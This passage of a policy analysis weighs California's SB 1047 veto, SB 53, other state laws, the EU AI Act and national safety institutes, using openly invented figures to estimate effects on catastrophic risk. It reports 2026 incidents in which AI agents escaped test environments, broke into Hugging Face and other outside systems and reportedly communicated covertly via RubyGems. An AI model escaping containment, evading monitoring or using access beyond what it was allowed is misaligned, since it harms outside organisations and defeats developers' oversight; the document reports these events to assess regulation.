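Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes they made to address opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, four years later than audits would have started under SB 1047.

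SB 53 introduces a reporting requirement for models used inside companies. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also follow their own published frameworks, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't.

After California, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and its sponsor, Alex Bores, built on SB 53, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors.

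The audit requirement came back in Illinois instead of California, but the change of state may not matter much. Developers usually offer the same model everywhere, so if an audit required by Illinois finds a serious weakness, fixing it could make the model safer for Californians too. It matters more which developers the Illinois law covers and what an auditor can demand to see.

### Congress and the state laws

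Congress could still override these state laws. It considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but failed to impose one, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Jacobs reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that Senator Ted Cruz then promised to revive the effort and called a patchwork of state standards "cataclysmic". The question was still open in November 2026, when Representative Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

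The veto's lasting effect depends on which of these two approaches Congress takes. Under Trahan's version, SB 1047 would probably have survived if Newsom had signed it, because it was stricter than most alternatives, so the veto would still matter. If Congress instead cancelled every state law on frontier models, the veto would make no legal difference from that day on.

Under both California texts, federal law prevails in any conflict. SB 53 also allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if it is at least roughly as strict. Replacing SB 53 with a federal law would therefore not necessarily reduce safety.

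### What a two-year delay might have cost

Suppose that the audits SB 1047 would have started in January 2026 arrive two years later because of the veto. All three inputs here are assumptions for illustration:

- The audits arrive two years late.
- The risk of catastrophe during those two years totals 0.4%.
- Audits would have removed 5% of that risk.

The delay then costs

0.4% × 0.05 = 0.02 percentage points

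or one chance in 5,000. The 0.4% is in line with the Wave 9 experts' median forecasts for rapid AI progress, which imply roughly 0.2 points of risk a year. Those forecasts are about an event that kills a tenth of humanity, so 0.02 points would amount to about 160,000 deaths in expectation. Someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times lower would get 1,600.

Losing a duty permanently adds more risk than delaying it. Suppose the ban on unreasonably risky releases would also have removed 5% of the risk, and no legislature ever revives it. Its absence adds 0.01 points of risk a year, which exceeds the risk added by the delayed audits after two years and reaches 0.1 points after ten.

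#### Effects on later laws

The veto may also have changed the chance that stronger laws pass elsewhere. Suppose a national law on frontier models would remove a tenth of the 2 points of risk expected over ten years, or 0.2 points. If the veto changed the chance of such a law by 10 percentage points, that would change the risk by 0.02 points, as much as the entire delay did:

| Change in the chance of a national law because of the veto | Indirect effect on risk | Total effect of the veto |
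|---|---|---|
| 20 points lower | +0.04 points | +0.06 points |
| 10 points lower | +0.02 points | +0.04 points |
| No change | 0 | +0.02 points |
| 10 points higher | −0.02 points | 0 |
| 20 points higher | −0.04 points | −0.02 points |

The veto may have made stronger laws less likely. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, other states could have copied a law with audits, a shutdown requirement and large penalties. Instead, their example was SB 53, which Newsom described as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The veto also showed companies that they could stop a bill after it had passed both houses, which may have encouraged them to push for the cuts to SB 53.

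But the veto may also have made regulation easier to pass. Large developers resisted SB 53 less than they had resisted SB 1047. Anthropic supported it openly, and OpenAI and Meta, which had both opposed the earlier bill, made approving statements about it, as Jacobs describes. New York and Illinois then passed laws too, and Illinois restored the audits that California had dropped. A stricter law in 2024 might have provoked an industry campaign that persuaded Congress to cancel all state AI laws. If signing SB 1047 had raised the chance of that by 15 percentage points, and state laws together reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points, the backlash would have added 0.015 points of risk, three-quarters as much as the delay added.

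Three states passed laws within two years, which is some evidence that the veto didn't stop regulation. It doesn't show that the veto helped, because models became far more capable over the same period and legislators had more reason to act with or without the veto.

### The arguments over size and direction

Supporters of SB 1047 thought the veto mattered because nothing else bound the companies. Senator Wiener responded, according to his office, that voluntary commitments are unenforceable and "rarely work out well for the public". Whether the veto had a large effect depends on how often developers would break their commitments when money is at stake. If they would keep them anyway, the bill would mainly have added audits and the threat of a lawsuit.

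Some critics, including Broughel in his Forbes column, expected the bill to do almost nothing about the most extreme risks. Newsom's point about small models could support that view. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be matched after two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, well below the bill's threshold. The state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the $100 million cost threshold would still have excluded the cheaper model.

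This weakens the bill but doesn't make it useless, because the largest models usually gain a dangerous ability first. The bill would have applied when the danger was new, while defenders still had time before cheap models gained the same ability. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that it might then need to pass another law.

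Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 over concerns about innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Fortune (2024) reports that Li, who runs an AI start-up, argued that the bill would harm innovation in the United States.

One concern was that the bill might lead some companies to stop releasing their best models as open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Developers would have had to shut down only the copies they controlled, which made publishing weights easier. But they would also have had to take reasonable care that modified copies didn't cause critical harm, unless someone else had spent enough on fine-tuning to count as the new developer, and a company can't supervise what strangers do with a downloaded model.

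Keeping American models closed could reduce misuse, but other effects might offset much of the benefit. Suppose it would lower the risk by 0.01 points if nobody had an alternative. If four-fifths of the people who would have misused the models switch to Chinese open models, the benefit falls to 0.002 points. If security researchers also lose tools that were lowering the risk by 0.003 points, closing the models raises the risk by 0.001 points overall.

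The concern about competitiveness is that SB 1047 would have shortened the American lead over China. In the earlier example of export controls, each month of lead that developers spent on safety removed 0.06 points of risk. If the bill had slowed American developers by two weeks, they would have lost half a month of lead. With a 25% chance that they would have spent that time on safety anyway, the delay would have added about 0.008 points of risk, less than the 0.02 points that two years of audits would have removed. With a 75% chance, it would have added about 0.023 points, slightly more than the audits would have removed. But a developer that spends two weeks on required tests is already using its lead for safety, so subtracting the whole loss would exaggerate the harm.

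Moving a company out of California might not have exempted it from SB 1047, because the bill defined a developer by the size of the model it trained and did not mention where the company had its offices. Opponents raised the concern about relocation again in 2025, when the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, warned that SB 53 could lead young companies to build elsewhere.

People in this debate argued about whether a threshold of $100 million was too high and whether start-ups would suffer. Both questions matter for an estimate of risk, but hardly anyone used their answers to estimate how much the bill would change the probability of catastrophe. A year later, the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 used examples to make its case, including one in which students at MIT used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Such an exercise is a reason to take a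 danger seriously, but it can't show how much of that danger a transparency law would remove.

The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reports the opposite complaint from the Chamber of Progress, that SB 53 makes developers prepare for "hypothetical risks" instead of demonstrable harms. Every catastrophe that a law is meant to prevent is hypothetical when legislators vote, so this objection can't settle whether the law is worth having. It does raise a fair question about staff time, because people who write compliance documents could have been doing other safety work.

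### Forecasting whether a bill will pass

Far more people bet on whether SB 1047 would become law than tried to estimate its effect. Manifold had a main market on enactment and a joint market on the bill and Llama 4. The joint market at one point implied an 8% chance of enactment, but this was a forecast only if traders set it before the veto on 29 September 2024.

Forecasting whether a bill will become law is easier than estimating its effect on risk, because the answer is yes or no and arrives on a known date. Forecasters can look at how similar bills fared, count likely votes and follow what a governor tells reporters. They can also score their forecasts afterwards, which can't be done for a claim that signing the bill would have lowered the risk by 0.02 points. Because SB 1047 was vetoed, someone who gave it a 60% chance of becoming law has a squared error of 0.36, while someone who gave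 it 20% has an error of 0.04. Over many bills, these scores show who forecasts well.

A correct forecast that a bill will pass may be of little use if the bill changes first. In early 2025, a campaigner could have correctly predicted that California would pass a frontier AI law that year. But if they had multiplied the probability of passage by the benefit of audits, they would have overestimated the law's benefit, because legislators removed the audits before the final vote.

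Amendments that make a bill easier to pass can also reduce its effect. Suppose a version with audits has a 50% chance of becoming law and would lower the risk by 0.04 points, while a version without them has a 90% chance and would lower it by 0.02. The expected reductions are 0.020 and 0.018 points, so the version with audits reduces expected risk slightly more despite being less likely to pass. A useful forecast would give the probability that each important provision becomes law.

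### What the 2026 break-ins show about disclosure laws

The first serious evidence on SB 53's effect appeared in July 2026, about half a year after the law came into force. That month, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own models had got into the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

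California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over an attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has found.

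SB 53 didn't prevent the break-ins, although the framework it requires must cover the risk of models getting around human oversight during internal use. How much this should lower an estimate of the law's value depends on how likely the break-ins were if the law works and if it doesn't. Suppose an analyst thought it equally likely that SB 53 greatly improves developers' conduct or that it does nothing, and expected a 30% chance of such an incident in its first year if the law works and 60% if it doesn't. After the incident, the probability that the law works falls from 50% to 33%, which is a meaningful drop but not enough to show from one summer's break-ins that the law is useless.

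#### Would the developers have had to report them?

It isn't clear that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The law defines a critical safety incident in four ways. Two require death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, but excludes evaluations designed to produce such deception. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the attack fits this definition.

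SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly than SB 53 does. It would have covered a model acting on its own initiative, or a critical failure of a developer's controls, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack fits that definition better. The narrowing was deliberate, as shown by the Assembly committee's analysis, which lists a change that limited some categories in SB 53 to incidents that cause harm.

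That change makes the risk of catastrophe harder to estimate. No AI catastrophe has happened, so near misses are among the few events from which researchers can learn how one might begin. Leaving them out of the law saves developers some paperwork, but the state then lacks the data it would need to judge whether the law is working.

SB 1047's shorter reporting deadline might have made little difference to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced the incident publicly on 21 July, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A reporting duty also can't help much while a developer doesn't know what its agents are doing. An auditor might have noticed weak monitoring earlier in the year, but a yearly audit could just as easily have taken place before the weakness appeared.

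#### Did the law change what companies disclosed?

SB 53 was supposed to encourage openness, but OpenAI might have published the technical and independent reports on the attack without the law, because Hugging Face already knew about the break-in and customers and investors would have demanded an explanation. Bonta alleges that the company still hasn't answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson says that it has engaged constructively with his office. The most relevant evidence may be the summaries of internal risk that SB 53 requires large developers to send to the state, but these are exempt from public records requests, so outside researchers can't compare them with what happened.

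Counting disclosed incidents doesn't answer the question either. Suppose that without a disclosure law there are 200 incidents a year and companies disclose 10% of them, or 20. If a law cuts the number of incidents to 150 and raises the share disclosed to 40%, disclosed incidents triple to 60 even though actual incidents have fallen by a quarter.

The lawsuit suggests that the veto of SB 1047 left California with more legal power than the bill's supporters feared. Bonta is suing under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged conduct. SB 1047 would have given him a more direct claim and possibly a much larger penalty, but an estimate of the bill's value should still subtract whatever he can achieve with the older laws. That will be easier to judge once a court has ruled.

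OpenAI's response to the break-ins points to a gap in SB 53. It asked California to amend the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. OpenAI could have done this monitoring without a legal requirement, and it may simply want its competitors to bear the same cost. Still, the request suggests that disclosure alone hadn't produced enough monitoring.

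In September, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the Illinois law, asked the leading developers to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. They said the pact should not replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. The request was notable coming from Wiener, who had expected little of voluntary commitments in 2024.

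From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The summary will combine incidents and leave out companies' names, so researchers won't be able to tell whether a particular developer improved. It may also omit break-ins that injure nobody, unless California broadens the definition of a critical safety incident.

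## The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the power to stop the release of a dangerous model within the EU, which California's SB 53 does not give the state. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so the Act can lower the probability of a catastrophe mainly by changing what foreign companies do. By early December the Commission had sent them questions but had not fined anyone or restricted a model.

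### The rules that bear on catastrophe

All providers of general-purpose models must document their models, give technical information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Publishing a model under an open licence doesn't exempt its developer from these extra duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

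The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A lower threshold covers copies of a dangerous model for longer as training them takes less compute. With the efficiency gains assumed for SB 1047, a copy trained two years after a 10²⁶-operation model would be far below California's threshold but just above the EU's.

In July 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and those who don't sign must show compliance some other way. The Code's safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, requires signatories to write a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks. By the time they release a model, they must also give a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that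 supervises these models. The risks that providers must address include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, and AI acting outside human control, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The rules therefore cover misuse and loss of control, but do little about a race between states.

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which an amending law postponed in July 2026. They will now apply from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 for products such as medical devices and toys. The amending law did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Someone estimating the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity can mostly ignore the delay. The delay matters more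 for a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, because the rules postponed to 2027 also cover AI in critical infrastructure, where the Wave 9 forecasters most often expected such an event to start.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Besides its powers to evaluate, restrict and fine, the Commission can demand information, order a provider to reduce a risk, and in extreme cases withdraw or recall a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation that has been in force since 10 August. The regulation sets out how providers must give access for evaluations and how the Commission conducts proceedings that may lead to a fine.

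The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor use after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that a second set of requests, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Some press reports combined the two sets, making the safety inquiry look wider than it was.

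The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions because of the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a press report relayed in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) reports that on 6 November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It received the companies' replies on 24 November (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*).

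Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the break-ins. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The agents escaped during tests, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore doubt that the Act applies, although a Commission official thinks it can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources also mention the argument that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

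This dispute could matter more for the risk of catastrophe than the size of any fine. Suppose the companies that sell models in the EU account for 3 percentage points of a 5% baseline risk, and half of that comes from models they are still testing or use only internally. If the Act doesn't cover those models, its reach falls from 0.6 to 0.3, which halves any estimate of its benefit. California's SB 53 is weaker in most respects, but it covers internal use.

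### How a European law could affect models built elsewhere

#### One model for every market

Companies that adapt a product to European rules often sell the same version everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. AI safety testing is a good candidate for this effect, because a developer that finds and fixes a dangerous ability before a European release has usually fixed it for American users too. Securing a model's weights against theft also protects people outside Europe. Duties that apply after release are easier to confine to Europe, because a company could monitor European users more closely or report only incidents that affect the EU.

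The evidence that this is happening is indirect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the Code, and Arab48 reports that the August requests also went to Chinese companies, but a signature doesn't show that a company changed anything. Compliance with a much cheaper duty has been discouraging. A year after providers had to start publishing summaries of their training data, more than 30 companies had neither published a detailed one nor joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. They may have held back because a summary could help copyright holders sue them. Still, it would be optimistic to assume that companies met expensive safety duties in a year when nobody could fine them.

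#### Keeping models out of Europe

Keeping a model out of the EU would probably have little direct effect on the probability of a global catastrophe. If people in the EU account for 15% of the misuse risk from a model, and a ban stops half of them while the rest use foreign accounts, the misuse risk falls by 7.5%. An epidemic started on another continent could still reach Europe. European defenders would also lose access to the model. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, seems aware of this drawback. She said in July that models with strong cyber capabilities must be safe and that Europeans must have access to them (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

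#### What regulators learn

The evidence that the Act gives regulators information is better, though the information has gaps. Commission officials said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the break-ins before announcing them publicly, according to The Indian Express. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Perhaps the Commission knew about the attack before the post appeared and Parliament didn't.

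In September OpenAI had still not filed a formal report on another incident, involving the software platform RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI's agents had reportedly used RubyGems to communicate before the Hugging Face attack. The law doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Virkkunen said in November that the Commission was receiving reports but had no overall picture, that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

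Some of the information has reached people who can use it. According to the European Commission, its scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, how well developers can monitor their models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Stieffatre explains in a report for Agence Europe that the panel can issue a "qualified alert" about a specific danger, after which the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. The information reduces risk only if it leads to action, such as ordering a developer to strengthen its test environment.

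#### Copies in other countries

Laws in California, New York and Illinois share some of the Act's duties, but legislators did not necessarily copy them from it. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches President Biden's 2023 order, not the Act, and developers had made voluntary safety commitments before either law applied. Huxiu notes that the Illinois law makes development itself a trigger for regulation, so the EU may be able to borrow from it in regulating unreleased models.

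The EU is also seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU has failed to persuade President Trump but hopes the new Congress will be more receptive. Until another government adopts a rule because of the Act, forecasters should assign only a small probability to benefits from this route.

### Measuring the change in conduct

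To measure whether the Act has changed what developers do, a researcher could record for each frontier model whether outsiders tested it before release, how many days they had, how many of the problems they found the developer fixed, and what the developer's safety framework and published reports commit it to. The researcher could then compare models from before and after August 2025, and signatories of the Code with non-signatories. Here is an invented result for the share of models that outsiders tested before release:

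| | Before the duties | After the duties | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 60% | 85% | +25 points |
| Non-signatories | 30% | 40% | +10 points |

After the Code, signatories are 45 points ahead of non-signatories, but they were already 30 points ahead before it. A company that already follows the Code's practices has to change little to sign, so careful companies are more likely to sign. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves 15 points, which may still overstate the Code's effect. If signatories had already been improving by 10 points more than non-signatories over each period of the same length before the Code existed, only 5 points remain.

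Subtracting the non-signatories' improvement can also hide a real effect, because the Act binds companies that don't sign the Code. If non-signatories improved by 10 points because of the Act, subtracting those points removes part of what the researcher wants to measure. Comparing signatories with non-signatories can help estimate the effect of signing the Code, but estimating the effect of the Act would require companies that it doesn't cover, and there are hardly any at the frontier.

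Events that affect every company also make the Act's effect harder to estimate. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three break-ins, according to Hardwareluxx. Anthropic announced them on 30 July, three days before the Commission's new powers took effect. A researcher who compared the first half of 2026 with the second could easily credit the Act with caution that the attack caused. Subtracting the change among non-signatories from the change among signatories would remove the attack's effect if both groups had reacted equally. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the most publicised incidents, both signed the Code, so signatories probably reacted more strongly.

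Counting incidents isn't much better. Huxiu lists Meta's Muse Spark among the models that got into outside systems during evaluations. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, so the incidents involve models from two signatories and one company that didn't sign. Three companies are too few for a comparison, and a company that searches 140,000 runs will find incidents that a less careful one misses.

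The Act's timetable allows a better test. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, while newer ones had to comply at once. A researcher could compare how one company treats its older and newer models, for example whether both receive new security tests. The company's culture and that summer's news would be the same for both groups. However, newer models are usually more capable and would get more attention even without the Act.

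The Commission may soon have most of the data for such studies, because its August questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. If it asked companies when they introduced each measure and published anonymous totals, researchers could check whether practices changed when the duties began or had already been changing.

### Why unused powers can matter

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the Wave 9 experts and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict an AI model's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. The experts put the chance at 75% by 2034. Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to Article 93 of the Act, which allows the Commission to order such measures. They also took Anthropic's decision to voluntarily withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities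 had arrived. Those who expected a later restriction thought that such voluntary restraint would make state action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology after its release.

The 50% is the chance that at least one of the three governments will restrict a release, so the EU's own chance may be lower. If the three were equally likely to act and decided independently, each would have a 21% chance, because 1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.5. If one alarming model would lead all three to act together, each could have a chance close to 50%.

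Even a small chance of enforcement can change what a developer does. Suppose a company has a yearly turnover of €50 billion, and so faces a maximum fine of €1.5 billion, and finishing its safety tests would delay a release at a cost of €200 million. If the fine is the only penalty, the company should finish the tests when skipping them carries more than a 13% chance of the maximum fine (200/1,500). If the Commission would also take the model off the European market, costing the company another €5 billion, a 3% chance of both penalties is enough (200/6,500).

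If companies comply because they expect enforcement, the Commission might never have to restrict anything, so the number of fines and bans is a poor measure of the Act's effect. An absence of fines could mean that companies comply or that the Commission is timid. It is also hard to tell when the effect began, because companies may act before enforcement starts. Mätzler describes supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative and says the AI Office now expects companies to have used that time to prepare. A study that treats August 2026 as the starting point would count those preparations as something companies would have done without enforcement.

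Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects the planned proceedings to raise tensions further. Companies that expect the Commission to back down have less reason to prepare, so its handling of OpenAI and Anthropic will influence other developers' decisions, whether or not it fines either company.

### Could the effect be zero or harmful?

There is a fairly strong case that the Act's effect is near zero. The leading developers tested their models before the Act applied, and American state laws now require some of what it requires. The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

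The EU's capacity to evaluate AI models is still small. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe, before the new powers took effect, that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety. The Commission is building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Virkkunen said in July that the EU aimed to have more evaluation capacity working by 2027.

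Supporters can reply that the overlap with state laws makes the Act a useful backup. Suppose it removes 1% of the covered risk while those laws stand, but would remove 4% if Congress cancelled them, and there is a 30% chance that Congress does. On average it removes 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 4% = 1.9% of the covered risk. Using the earlier figure of 3 percentage points for covered risk, that is a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points. These inputs are invented, but the example shows that a law can have value even if it changes little in most futures. The reduction would be about half as large if the Act doesn't cover unreleased models.

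The Act could also do harm if companies delay releases that European defenders need or move safety staff from research to paperwork. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports Virkkunen's warning that competition may push companies to sell models they haven't tested enough. A rule that binds every company selling in Europe should reduce that pressure, because being careful puts a developer at less of a disadvantage there, but it doesn't reduce the pressure from rivals that can do without the European market.

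A dispute with Washington might do more harm. If a global agreement on frontier models would lower the risk by 0.5 points, a dispute that made the agreement 12 percentage points less likely would cancel the whole 0.06-point benefit. Twelve points is a large effect to attribute to one dispute, especially since the EU had failed to win Trump over before it opened any proceedings. An estimate close to zero is easier to defend than one of net harm, at least until the AI Office can test models itself and the Commission or a court decides whether the Act covers models before release.

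## National AI safety institutes

The British and American safety institutes can test frontier models but can't order anyone to change or withhold one, so their results matter only if someone else acts on them. The EU's AI Office has legal power over models but is still building the capacity to test them.

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and narrowed the institute's work to risks with security implications. Developers voluntarily give AISI access to their models, often before release. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI can also switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, which lets it measure what a model can do without them.

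The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, which implies that AISI receives roughly $80 million. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director.

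### The value of a test without a veto

The value of a test is the product of three factors:

reduction in risk = chance of finding a serious fault the developer missed × chance that someone acts on it × risk removed by the action

The following invented example covers one model about to be released. Risks are in chances per million, so 100 per million is 0.01 percentage points.

- There is a 10% chance that the model has a serious fault its developer missed, which would add 100 per million to the probability of catastrophe.
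- The institute's test finds such a fault 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm.
- Fixing the fault delays the release by a month. The delay itself adds 20 per million, because network defenders have to wait for a better tool, so the fix removes 80 per million overall.
- The developer acts on half of the institute's findings.

The test then lowers the risk by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 80 = 3.2 per million. An institute that tests ten such models a year lowers it by 32 per million, or 0.0032 percentage points. That is about a third of the yearly benefit assumed for SB 1047's audits. If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, the institute saves about 26,000 lives a year in expectation.

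| Change to the example | Reduction in risk, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 |
| The developer acts on every finding | 6.4 |
| The developer releases on schedule whatever the test finds | 0 |
| The developer would have fixed the fault before release anyway | 0 |
| A month's delay adds 120 per million instead of 20 | 0 |

The last three rows are zero because no finding could improve a decision, so the test wouldn't reduce the risk however good the science was. In the final row, even a confirmed fault doesn't justify waiting, so a developer who wants to minimise risk would release the model anyway.

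Passing a test can also change a government's decision. If the chance of a hidden fault were 30%, releasing the model untested would add an average of 30 per million to the risk, while delaying it for a month of rework would add 20. Without a test, a cautious government would therefore delay every model. Testing would let it delay only the models that fail, cutting the average added risk from 20 to 10.8 per million. Most of that benefit comes from releasing sound models sooner.

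### Early access under the 2026 American order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. This section of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence.

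The benchmark covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was unremarkable at hacking wouldn't qualify, so the order does little about the risk of biological misuse.

An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. If testers find a given fault at a steady rate and have a 60% chance of finding it within 30 days, they would have a 94% chance within 90 days. But the longer window would also delay defenders' access to the model, and would probably lead fewer developers to volunteer.

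*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House finished the detailed framework for voluntary AI testing on 3 August but didn't disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

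In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. She proposes that independent research centres already working for the Defense Department assess the standards, and that criteria for trusted partners be published. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that without such criteria, the government could use the process against companies it is in conflict with. A developer that fears this has a reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

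### Whether tests have changed releases

The best-documented case of a fault leading to a fix is Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, which would have unlocked a wide range of the model's cyber abilities.

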